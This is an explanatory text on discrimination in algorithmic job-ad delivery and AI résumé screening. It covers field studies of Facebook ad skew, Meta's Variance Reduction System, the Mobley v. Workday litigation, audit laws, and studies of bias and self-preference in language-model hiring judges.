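In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) field-tested an advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They placed it on Facebook in 191 countries, in each case targeting men and women over 18 with the same maximum bid for both. The table shows who saw it. The last column gives an estimate, from separate data, of how much more Facebook advised advertisers to bid for women than for men of the same age.

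| Age | Men's views | Women's views | Extra views for men | Extra suggested bid for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 15% | 2 cents |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 34% | 13 cents |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 45% | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 37% | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 401,925 | 329,924 | 22% | 8 cents |
| All | 2,531,798 | 1,983,915 | 28% | 5 cents |

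Lack of interest among women can't explain the gap, because on average 0.167% of their views led to a click, compared with 0.131% of men's. Women also made up 54% of Facebook's US users, so they were not scarce there. The gap was unrelated to World Bank measures of women's education, employment and equality in each country.

Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that other advertisers had outbid the campaign for women. Data from an online retailer suggest why advertisers would pay more to reach women, who were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts after clicking on its adverts. But Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on price suggestive, and the table supports their conclusion only loosely. At ages 45 to 54, men had 37% more views, although the suggested bid for women was only 3 cents higher. The platform may also have wrongly predicted that women wouldn't be interested,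 although their click rates show that they were.

Women also received fewer views than men on three other platforms, with about 41% of views on Google's advertising network, 44% on Twitter and 14% on Instagram. Men clicked more often on Instagram, so price and prediction may both have contributed to the gap there.

An advertiser could fix the imbalance by running one campaign for women and another for men. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, Facebook rejected the adverts, because its rules against discrimination did not let a job advert exclude either sex.

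### Separating price from predicted relevance

Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, separated the two causes by changing one thing at a time. To test price, they ran the same advert, targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones, a shift in the direction the worked example predicts.

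To test the effect of prediction, the researchers kept the budget, target audience and timing the same and changed the content. Every advert then faced the same competition for men and for women, so competition could not explain differences between adverts. Over 75% of the people who saw a bodybuilding advert were men, and over 90% of those who saw a cosmetics advert were women, mostly because of the pictures. The imbalance was there from the start, before users' reactions could have caused it.

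The team then made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. In a test on all US users, men still made up about 60% of the audience for adverts with hidden pictures of stereotypically male subjects, and about 45% for those with stereotypically female subjects. People couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had presumably classified the pictures and predicted who would respond.

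The gaps were much larger for real job adverts. The team advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five different pictures. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Facebook does not report race, so the team chose Black voters from some parts of North Carolina and white voters from others, and inferred race from location. Men's share of the audience ranged from 90% to 15% depending on the job, whereas changing the budget had moved it by a little over ten percentage points. Predicted relevance therefore mattered far more than budget in these tests.

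### Jobs that need the same qualifications

A platform could reply that more men than women are qualified for lumber work. US law allows employers to favour people with qualifications that a job really requires. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this defence with pairs of similar jobs at companies that employ different shares of women. One pair was delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller.

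Both adverts in a pair ran at the same time for the same audience, so differences in qualifications would affect them equally. In all nine trials, three for each pair, Facebook showed the advert from the employer or industry with more women to a higher share of women. When the team asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, instead of those most likely to act, the gaps narrowed but remained statistically significant in seven of nine trials, so the advertiser's choice of goal explains only part of the skew.

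On LinkedIn, eight of the nine trials showed no significant gap, and the ninth showed a gap in the opposite direction from the one expected. These trials were too small to rule out modest gaps. In one, women made up 49% of the Domino's views and 54% of the Instacart views, a difference that could be due to chance or to a real gap of several points.

### Meta's settlement and its correction system

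The US Department of Justice sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over how it delivered housing adverts. In a 2022 settlement, Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System. It introduced the system for housing adverts in 2023 and later extended it to employment and credit adverts, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). The settlement covers only housing, so the extension to job adverts is voluntary.

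The system sets a target for each advert based on the people it could reach. If women received 50% of all the adverts shown to those people in the past 30 days, they should receive about 50% of this advert's views. While the advert runs, the system measures each group's share of the views and calculates the variance, which is

½ × the sum of the differences between each group's target share and its actual share.

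In the worked example with a $5 budget, men had 80% of the views. If the target is 50%, the variance is ½ × (30 + 30) = 30%, so 30% of all views would have to move from men to women.

The system then raises or lowers Meta's bids to bring the shares closer to the target. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, but it does not give either to the part of the system that adjusts bids for an individual. That part receives the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as using sex or race directly.

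When one group is more expensive to reach, splitting views equally between groups means the same budget buys fewer views in total. In the worked example, $5 buys at most 200 views by men and 200 by women if the numbers must be equal. Women's views double from 100 to 200, but the total falls from 500 to 400.

For housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, the settlement requires a variance of no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of adverts and for estimated race in 81%. A 60–40 split passes if the target is 50–50. The consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta pays, checks compliance using figures that Meta supplies every four months. It recalculates the variance and compares the results with the targets, but it runs no test adverts, sees no internal data and receives no information about costs. Guidehouse could catch a mistake in Meta's calculations but would probably miss a fault in the underlying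 counts. Its reports cover only housing, so they are not evidence that the system works for jobs.

### Testing the correction from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the system in 36 pairs of campaigns. Each pair used the same advert, for products such as shampoo or university courses, and the same $20 budget. The team labelled one copy as a housing advert, which switched the system on.

The system greatly reduced racial skew. The variance was above 10% in all 18 comparisons by race without the system, but below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15 of those. The exact figures are uncertain because the team could not see Meta's targets. They estimated the targets from the average results of the corrected adverts, which makes those adverts look closer to the target.

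Labelling an advert as a job advert had much less effect. The team ran a hair-product advert, which Facebook tended to show to Black women, under different labels.

| Label | Black people's share of views |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The housing label lowered the share by nearly 20 percentage points, and the employment label lowered it by only about 5. This difference doesn't depend on the estimated target, but it comes from a single advert shown to three audiences. It suggests Meta corrects job adverts less strictly than the housing adverts it has to report on.

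Across the 36 pairs, the corrected adverts reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product advert, both groups had fewer viewers, whether the team compared Black and white people or women and men. Equality in those cases came partly from this drop in viewers.

Much of this loss seems avoidable. The team divided a $20 budget into four campaigns of $5, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most tests, the four campaigns together reached more people from every group than Meta's system did with the same money. Advertisers often don't know the race or sex of their audience, but Meta could use its own estimates to split budgets for them.

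The settlement's rules also have gaps. They count views rather than people, so showing an advert once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. They also give a small advert the same weight as a large one. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, the largest 19% received 79% of the views. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta does this.

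### The Dutch ruling of 2025

European campaigners have challenged how Facebook delivers job adverts. The campaign group Global Witness paid to run real vacancies from the job site Indeed on Facebook, using neutral pictures and wording, as a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann explained in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). Facebook showed mechanic jobs mostly to men and preschool teaching jobs mostly to women. Global Witness found similar biases in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA.

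The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on the Dutch complaint on 18 February 2025. It found that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to stop it from reinforcing gender stereotypes (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). The Institute found indirect discrimination, which, like disparate impact in US law, does not require intent.

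Meta lost because it failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. Putting the burden of proof on the company helps outsiders, who can measure the skew in an advert's audience but can't see the bids and predictions that produced it.

### Does relevance serve users?

Ali and colleagues quote Facebook's main defence of its predictions, which is that "we try to show people the ads that are most pertinent to them". This defence is reasonable for entertainment. In the researchers' tests, the audience was 80% white for an advert about country albums and 13% white for one about hip-hop albums, but someone who misses a list of albums loses little.

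The defence that delivery follows interest is weaker for jobs. Women were more likely than men to click on the science-careers advert when they saw it, but it was shown to them less often, so its delivery did not follow interest. In the case of the paired adverts, women may still have been more interested in Instacart than in Domino's, because equal qualifications don't imply equal interest.

But even an accurate prediction about a group can exclude individuals who differ from most of its members. In the second worked example, suppose that 0.9% of women would click, instead of 1.5%. Showing the advert to a woman would then be worth 0.9 cents, less than the lowest rival bid of 1 cent, so the advert would reach no women, including those who would have clicked.

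Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off relevance ranking for housing, job and credit adverts while keeping it on for other products. People who find the ranking useful could leave it on, and the number who turned it off would give some indication of how well it serves users.

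## Résumé screening and the Workday lawsuit

Software may sort job applications before a recruiter reads them. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The best-known legal challenge to these tools is *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in the federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, a job seeker, says that the AI features in Workday's hiring software discriminate against Black, older and disabled applicants. Workday denies this, and no court has yet decided who is right. But the judge has ruled that discrimination law written for employers can also apply to a software vendor.

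### How a screener learns from past hires

An employer can train a résumé screening model on past applications, each labeled by whether it hired the applicant. The labels record recruiters' decisions, which may not reflect how well each applicant would have done the job.

In this invented example, 800 men and 200 women of equal ability applied to a company, which hired 20% of the men and 10% of the women. Half the women and 5% of the men mentioned netball on their résumés, but recruiters ignored it.

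| Résumé | Applicants | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions netball | 140 | 18 | 13% |
| Does not mention netball | 860 | 162 | 19% |

A model trained on these résumés without the applicants' sex will learn to give lower scores to résumés that mention netball, because most of the people who mention it are women and the company hired fewer women. The model will also give lower scores to the 40 men who play netball.

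Amazon's abandoned résumé tool, described earlier, learned similar penalties. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) that the company built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms. The models gave little weight to common programming skills, presumably because skills that nearly every applicant lists don't help distinguish those hired from those rejected. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés.

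Mobley alleges that one Workday feature, Assessment Connector, learned only from each company's current employees. A model trained that way has no rejected applicants to learn from, so it may favour people who resemble the existing staff. Workday disputes that its tools work like this, and told the court that Assessment Connector only links employers to other companies' AI.

Another feature, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application, and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A tool like this could put older applicants at a disadvantage even without learning from past hires, for example if it failed to recognise the names of older qualifications.

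### Mobley's claim

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. His résumé shows that he graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, in 1995, so it contains proxies for his race and age. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes one application he sent at 12:55 a.m. that was rejected by 1:50 a.m. Mobley also says Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job with the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

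He first complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

A hundred refusals are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. According to testimony the plaintiffs cite, employers received over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications (Dayton's BIN 1340, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). If every application had this average chance, the probability of 100 refusals in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. For someone with a quarter of the average chance, it would be about 15%. A refusal in the middle of the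 night suggests that a computer sent it, but the computer may have been applying a simple rule written by the employer, such as requiring a licence.

### Can a vendor be the employer's agent?

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency", according to the law firm Proskauer. His amended complaint argued instead that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. Federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents.

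Lin accepted this argument in July 2024. She reasoned that if employers hand over a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting applicants, whoever performs it can be liable, whether a person or software does the work. By contrast, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, she said the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the program plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

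She also reasoned that vendors should be liable as agents because otherwise nobody would be liable for some intentional discrimination. If a vendor secretly built a tool that rejected everyone from historically Black colleges, the employers using it would not know, so they would not have discriminated intentionally.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. The remaining claim, disparate impact, requires the plaintiffs to show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and prove that it caused the disparity. At that stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that employers delegated decisions to Workday.

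"Our customers maintain full control of their hiring processes," a Workday spokesperson told HR Dive, adding that the technology considers only job qualifications. If recruiters ignore the grades, the plaintiffs will struggle to prove that the tool caused their rejections. But a tool can affect decisions without making them, since a recruiter with 500 applications may never open the ones graded "low".

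### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed for now as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". An applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending them, and either passed the result to the employer or rejected them automatically. Lin left the two sides to work out whether a grade of "good" counts as a recommendation.

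Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep the people affected from hearing about the case.

In March 2026 the judge ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have decided the opposite (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A later appeal could therefore still end the age claim without anyone having measured what the software does.

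Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 let the plaintiffs use California's discrimination law even for people who live and apply for jobs in other states. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the complaint described Workday as designing and running its tools from its California headquarters, and that state law makes a vendor liable for its own conduct. Lin also allowed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma, who says the software treats medical leave and employment gaps as signs of illness. She removed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

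On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. In a second filing, it opposed the plaintiffs' request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the collective's members. It also says the three disputed features came from two companies, which trained them on different data, and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

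Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is sensible, but the plaintiffs' accounts can't show whether the feature made a difference, because most applications fail at both kinds of employer. A useful test would measure the gap between older and younger applicants' success rates at each kind of employer and compare the two gaps.

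### Tests in which only the name changes

Employers can now screen résumés with general-purpose language models, without training a model on their own past hires. One method uses a model to turn the job description and each résumé into lists of numbers, then ranks the résumés by how close their numbers are to the job description's. The other gives a chatbot both texts and asks it for a score or a decision. In either case, any bias comes from the model's general training or the employer's instructions.

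Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested the first method in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024). They used more than 500 real résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, put names typical of Black or white men or women on the résumés, and ranked them with three models. The models favoured white names by a statistically significant margin in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. These percentages don't show how large the gaps were, and with enough comparisons even a small gap is statistically significant.

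Tests of chatbots often find the opposite bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. When the prompt also included realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The differences always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of the bias.

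*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several slightly older chatbots by having them score about 361,000 résumés. Women got higher scores than equally qualified men, but Black men got lower ones. The differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. In Törnberg's 2026 experiment, described earlier, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable.

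In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2025), David Rozado found that the gender bias he measured depended on how he asked models to judge candidates. He gave 22 models pairs of equally qualified candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they rated the same résumés one at a time, the difference in scores between men and women was negligible.

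Both of Rozado's results can come from the same small preference. If a model rates women a tenth of a point higher on a ten-point scale, their average ratings look the same as men's, but that tenth of a point can decide every choice between an equally qualified man and woman. A strict limit on the number of places has a similar effect, which may be partly why Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps with realistic prompts.

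The type of model probably matters too. If developers have overcorrected chatbots, as Törnberg suspects, models built to compare texts may not have the same problem, because they often get less training from human feedback. Wilson and Caliskan found that, besides the race and sex a name suggests, its frequency in written text also affected the ranking, as did the length of the résumé.

None of these studies tested Workday's features, and none dealt with age, the subject of the 15,000-person collective action. A paired test for age is harder to design, because changing the graduation year also changes how much experience a person could have. An employer that wants to know how its screener behaves should test it with its real prompt, job descriptions and number of places, since the bias found in another setup may not even be in the same direction.

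### The four-fifths rule

US agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a quick check for disparate impact by race or sex. It divides a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A result below 80% counts as evidence of disparate impact. If an employer interviews 60 of 200 men (30%) and 42 of 200 women (21%), the ratio is 70% and the employer fails the check. The employer may still have acted lawfully if it can show that its selection method is job-related and necessary for the business.

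The rule raises many false alarms in small samples. Suppose an employer gets 20 applications from men and 20 from women, and everyone has the same 30% chance of an interview. One sex's interview rate will fall below 80% of the other's about 62% of the time. With 2,000 applications from each, this would almost never happen. An employer that fills one job at a time may therefore never have enough applicants for the rule to be informative.

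The ratio also falls as the threshold rises, as it did in the college example. Suppose men's and women's scores each follow a normal curve, and men score a tenth of a standard deviation higher on average. If 50% of women clear the threshold, 54% of men do, and the ratio is 93%. If only 2% of women clear it, 2.5% of men do, and the ratio is 79%, so a screener that passes at one employer can fail at a more selective one.

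Combining records from the many employers that use one vendor gives a larger sample, but it can create a gap between men and women that no single employer has. Suppose one employer accepts 50% of applicants and another accepts 10%, regardless of sex. If 800 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women apply to the first employer, and the rest apply to the second, 42% of the men and 30% of the women are accepted overall. The women's rate is then 71% of the men's. An auditor can avoid this by comparing men and women who applied for the same job and then combining those comparisons.

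The rule also can't show whether every employer is refusing the same people. In the next example, ten employers each accept 30% of men and 27% of women, a ratio of 90%, so all ten pass.

| Screening at the ten employers | Men rejected by all ten | Women rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated screeners | 3% | 4% |
| One shared score and threshold | 70% | 73% |

If employers use unrelated screeners, an applicant wrongly rejected by one will probably succeed at another, whereas a shared score would repeat the first mistake nine times. Workday's software should fall somewhere in between, because it compares each application with a particular job and employers choose their own settings. Measuring how close it comes to a shared score would require the same applicant's results from many employers.

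### Who holds the records

By the plaintiffs' figures, employers using Workday get about 13 applications for each offer they make, so software that ranks applicants can save employers a lot of work. A wrong rejection mostly hurts the applicant. The employer loses a good candidate but never finds out, and as long as it fills the job, it has little reason to check the people it turned away. A vendor wants to keep those employers as customers, and applicants can't avoid its software if the employer they want uses it.

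Applicants know only about their own rejections. Workday stores the applications and grades, but its contracts restrict its access to applicants' personal data. In May 2025 Lin thought the company could probably get the data needed to notify people about the case, since the contracts make an exception for court orders. A year later Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that this exception did not give Workday legal control of its customers' data, so the plaintiffs could not demand it from Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some companies the plaintiffs had approached told them to ask Workday instead.

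In its November filing, Workday said that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data they obtained does not include it. The expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. The plaintiffs may be partly to blame for the gaps in their evidence. They said Workday had handed over data late or incompletely, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) criticised their lawyers for waiting until a week before a deadline to ask for six more months.

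Workday has tested its tools for bias and says publicly that it does so to confirm they do not harm protected groups. Beeler ruled that the plaintiffs could not have the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice, which made it confidential. Workday's public mentions of the tests did not change that. Maatman and colleagues, who write for companies defending such cases, advise them to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. The ruling gives vendors a reason to test in a way that keeps the results from the people best placed to challenge them. Vendors would reply that some of them would not test at all without confidentiality.

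Beeler did order Workday to produce the reports it files with the government on its own workforce, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. Those reports may show whether Workday knew of possible disparities, but they cover only one employer among thousands.

### New York City's audit law

New York City tried to solve the problem of access with Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The audit reports selection rates and their ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no ratio that a tool must reach. The audit does not have to cover disability or age, so it might not have tested Mobley's age claim.

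Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, because the city's rules cover only tools that carry decisive weight in a decision. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many didn't use a tool it covers.

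In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law, covering July 2023 to June 2025, and called its enforcement "ineffective". The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city's telephone helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools, so genuine complaints may never have reached the agency.

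*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the agency has agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. If the law is enforced, a year of violations could therefore cost over $180,000.

### Federal and state law in 2026

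The federal government has largely stopped bringing disparate impact claims, the kind on which Mobley's case depends. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC supported him in 2024, citing guidance on AI and disparate impact that it later deleted. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to give such claims low priority. That September the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, according to the Associated Press. The health department's rule change of July 2026, described earlier, applies to programmes that receive federal money and does not change the law on hiring.

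Private lawsuits can continue because Congress wrote disparate impact into the main law on job discrimination in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. The age claim is less secure because Lin relied partly on the EEOC's long-standing reading of the age law when she ruled in March 2026 that applicants can bring it. If the agency changed that reading, Workday would have a stronger argument on appeal.

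Some states have moved in the other direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Since October, Connecticut has barred employers from defending themselves by arguing that an automated tool made the decision. Mills notes that the state's human rights commission may consider an employer's bias testing but does not have to. To get credit for its tests, an employer will probably have to disclose them, and for a tool like Workday's it may also need the vendor's results.

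## Job applications written by one AI and judged by another

The audits in the last section changed only the name on a résumé. Many applicants now use a language model to reword their résumés without changing the facts. If the employer also uses a language model to screen applications, the choice of writing tool may affect who gets an interview.

Self-preference is a language model's tendency to rate text it wrote above equivalent text from another source. It can happen because each model has its own style. Two models given the same career history will use different phrases and put different facts first. A model that judges résumés learned what good writing looks like from much the same text and human ratings that shaped its own style, so it may give higher marks to text like its own. This would give an advantage to applicants who happen to use the employer's model, even if neither they nor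 the employer knew about it.

### Models judging their own summaries

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 résumés that people in 24 occupations had written before generative AI was common. They removed the short summary from each résumé and had nine language models write new ones from the rest of the document. Each model then saw its own summary and the applicant's original for the same person, and had to choose the stronger candidate.

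After an adjustment for quality, six of the nine models strongly preferred their own summaries, choosing them 67 to 82 percentage points more often than those written by applicants. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest gap, 82 points, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and an equally good one by the applicant about 9% of the time.

The adjustment used a regression that included each summary's length, vocabulary, grammar, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. As a second check, 18 people each compared 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models in this check consistently chose their own summaries, even when people thought the applicant's was better.

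Neither check fully accounts for differences in content. The models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, while applicants had written whatever they liked, and the judging model saw only the summaries. In one example, the applicant mentions a friendly attitude and critical thinking, while GPT-4o's version lists a degree, two languages and four kinds of job. A recruiter who saw only those two texts might reasonably choose the second. Xu and colleagues therefore ran another version of the test, in which the models could reword the applicant's summary but not add or remove facts. They estimated by regression that the gap for the same six models was between 47 and 69 points. Better information probably explains some of the original preference, but wording alone had a large effect.

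A model that favors its own text over an applicant's may favor AI-written text in general. To test this, the team had three models compare their own summaries with each other's. The table gives the adjusted gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the judging model favored its own version.

| Judging model | Against the applicant's | Against GPT-4o's | Against DeepSeek-V3's | Against LLaMA 3.3 70B's |
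|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | – | −18 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 12 | – | 16 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 | −3 | 2 | – |

Only DeepSeek-V3 clearly preferred its own summaries to both of the other models', and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. When the team used people's judgements of quality instead of the regression, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's. The smaller gaps also depend on the task, since LLaMA preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 33 points in the rewording test. In these results, using any of the three tools mattered much more than using the same one as the employer.

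Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. They gave a model ten summaries, two for each of five people, and asked it to pick four. Users of the judging model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation, and the advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. If these percentages are relative increases, AI-written summaries filled about 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places on average, compared with two in an even split. But the paper also uses "more likely" for differences between two rates, and the advantage would be larger if it does so here.

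### Two remedies

The first remedy was to tell the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The second was to take a majority vote among the main model and two much smaller ones, LLaMA 3.2 1B and 3B, which showed little or no self-preference.

| Judging model | Gap with no remedy | Gap with the instruction | Gap with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
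| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction worked well for only one of the three models. The vote worked for all three, but random votes would also reduce bias. The small models' choices had little connection with who wrote a summary or with any measured feature of the writing. Replacing them with two coin tosses would overrule the main model a quarter of the time, which alone would halve any gap but would also weaken the main model's preference for better candidates. Xu and colleagues measured how much bias remained, but not whether the panel could still identify the stronger of two different candidates. An employer should test that before using the vote.

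### Eleven writers and nine judges

Even if all applicants use AI, some tools may serve them better than others. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had eleven models write cover letters for the same people. Nine of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, run on companies' servers. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, are small enough to run on a laptop. For each of ten jobs, each model wrote letters for 50 candidates, making 5,500 letters in total.

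The nine server-based models then judged the candidates on a scale from 1 to 10. They saw the CV alone, the letter alone, or both, and scored each case four times, for a total of 414,000 scores. The table shows results for five of the writers. The middle column compares each writer's letters with the average letter for the same candidate. The last column shows how often a candidate scored higher with that writer's letter than with another writer's when the judge also saw the CV.

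| Writer | Score above or below average, letter alone | Comparisons won, letter and CV |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.45 | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.12 | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.19 | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | −0.26 | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.53 | 36% |

The two laptop models came last in both conditions. But the choice of writer mattered much less once the judge could see the CV. The highest-rated writer's advantage fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. By comparison, judges who saw only the CV scored strong candidates 2.25 points higher on average than weaker ones. Some self-preference remained when judges could see the CV. DeepSeek V4 Flash preferred its own letters by 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own.

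These gaps are much smaller than Xu and colleagues' 82 points, but the two studies measured different things. Xu and colleagues used a forced choice between two summaries, which magnifies a slight preference, as in the earlier tests with men's and women's names. They also compared AI-written text with people's own writing, while Pagan and colleagues compared AI tools with one another.

A small difference in score can still decide the outcome for someone near the threshold. To see how often, Pagan and colleagues had each judge rank a job's 50 candidates by CV and called the top 25 strong. They then gave the strong candidates letters from one model and the others letters from another, and counted how many strong candidates dropped out of the top 25. When everyone used the same model, adding letters displaced about two strong candidates. In the worst of the 110 possible pairings, where the strong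 candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the others used DeepSeek V3.2, about 1.8 more lost their places, roughly doubling the number. With some judges, the extra loss reached 3.2.

### What the judges liked

Pagan and colleagues measured 19 features of the letters, such as length, readability and emotional tone, and estimated how much each one affected the score when the judge saw only the letter. Similarity to the job advert had by far the largest effect, and it raised the scores from all nine judges. The judges also gave higher scores to readable letters and lower scores to those with many paragraphs or a flat or angry tone.

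These preferences explain much of the ranking. GPT-4o-mini's letters stayed closest to the adverts and came a close second when judges saw only the letter. The judges preferred longer letters, and DeepSeek-R1-8B's averaged 288 words, although the instructions asked for 350 to 400. The measured features explained almost as much of the variation in scores as knowing which model had written each letter.

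This makes it less likely that the judges were reacting to a hidden mark of authorship. Xu and colleagues think self-preference comes partly from models' ability to recognise their own text, but a judge can favour a letter for its qualities without recognising it as its own. If style is the cause, an applicant with a weak tool may recover some of the loss by asking for a longer letter that follows the advert more closely.

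### Does a worse tool mean a poorer applicant?

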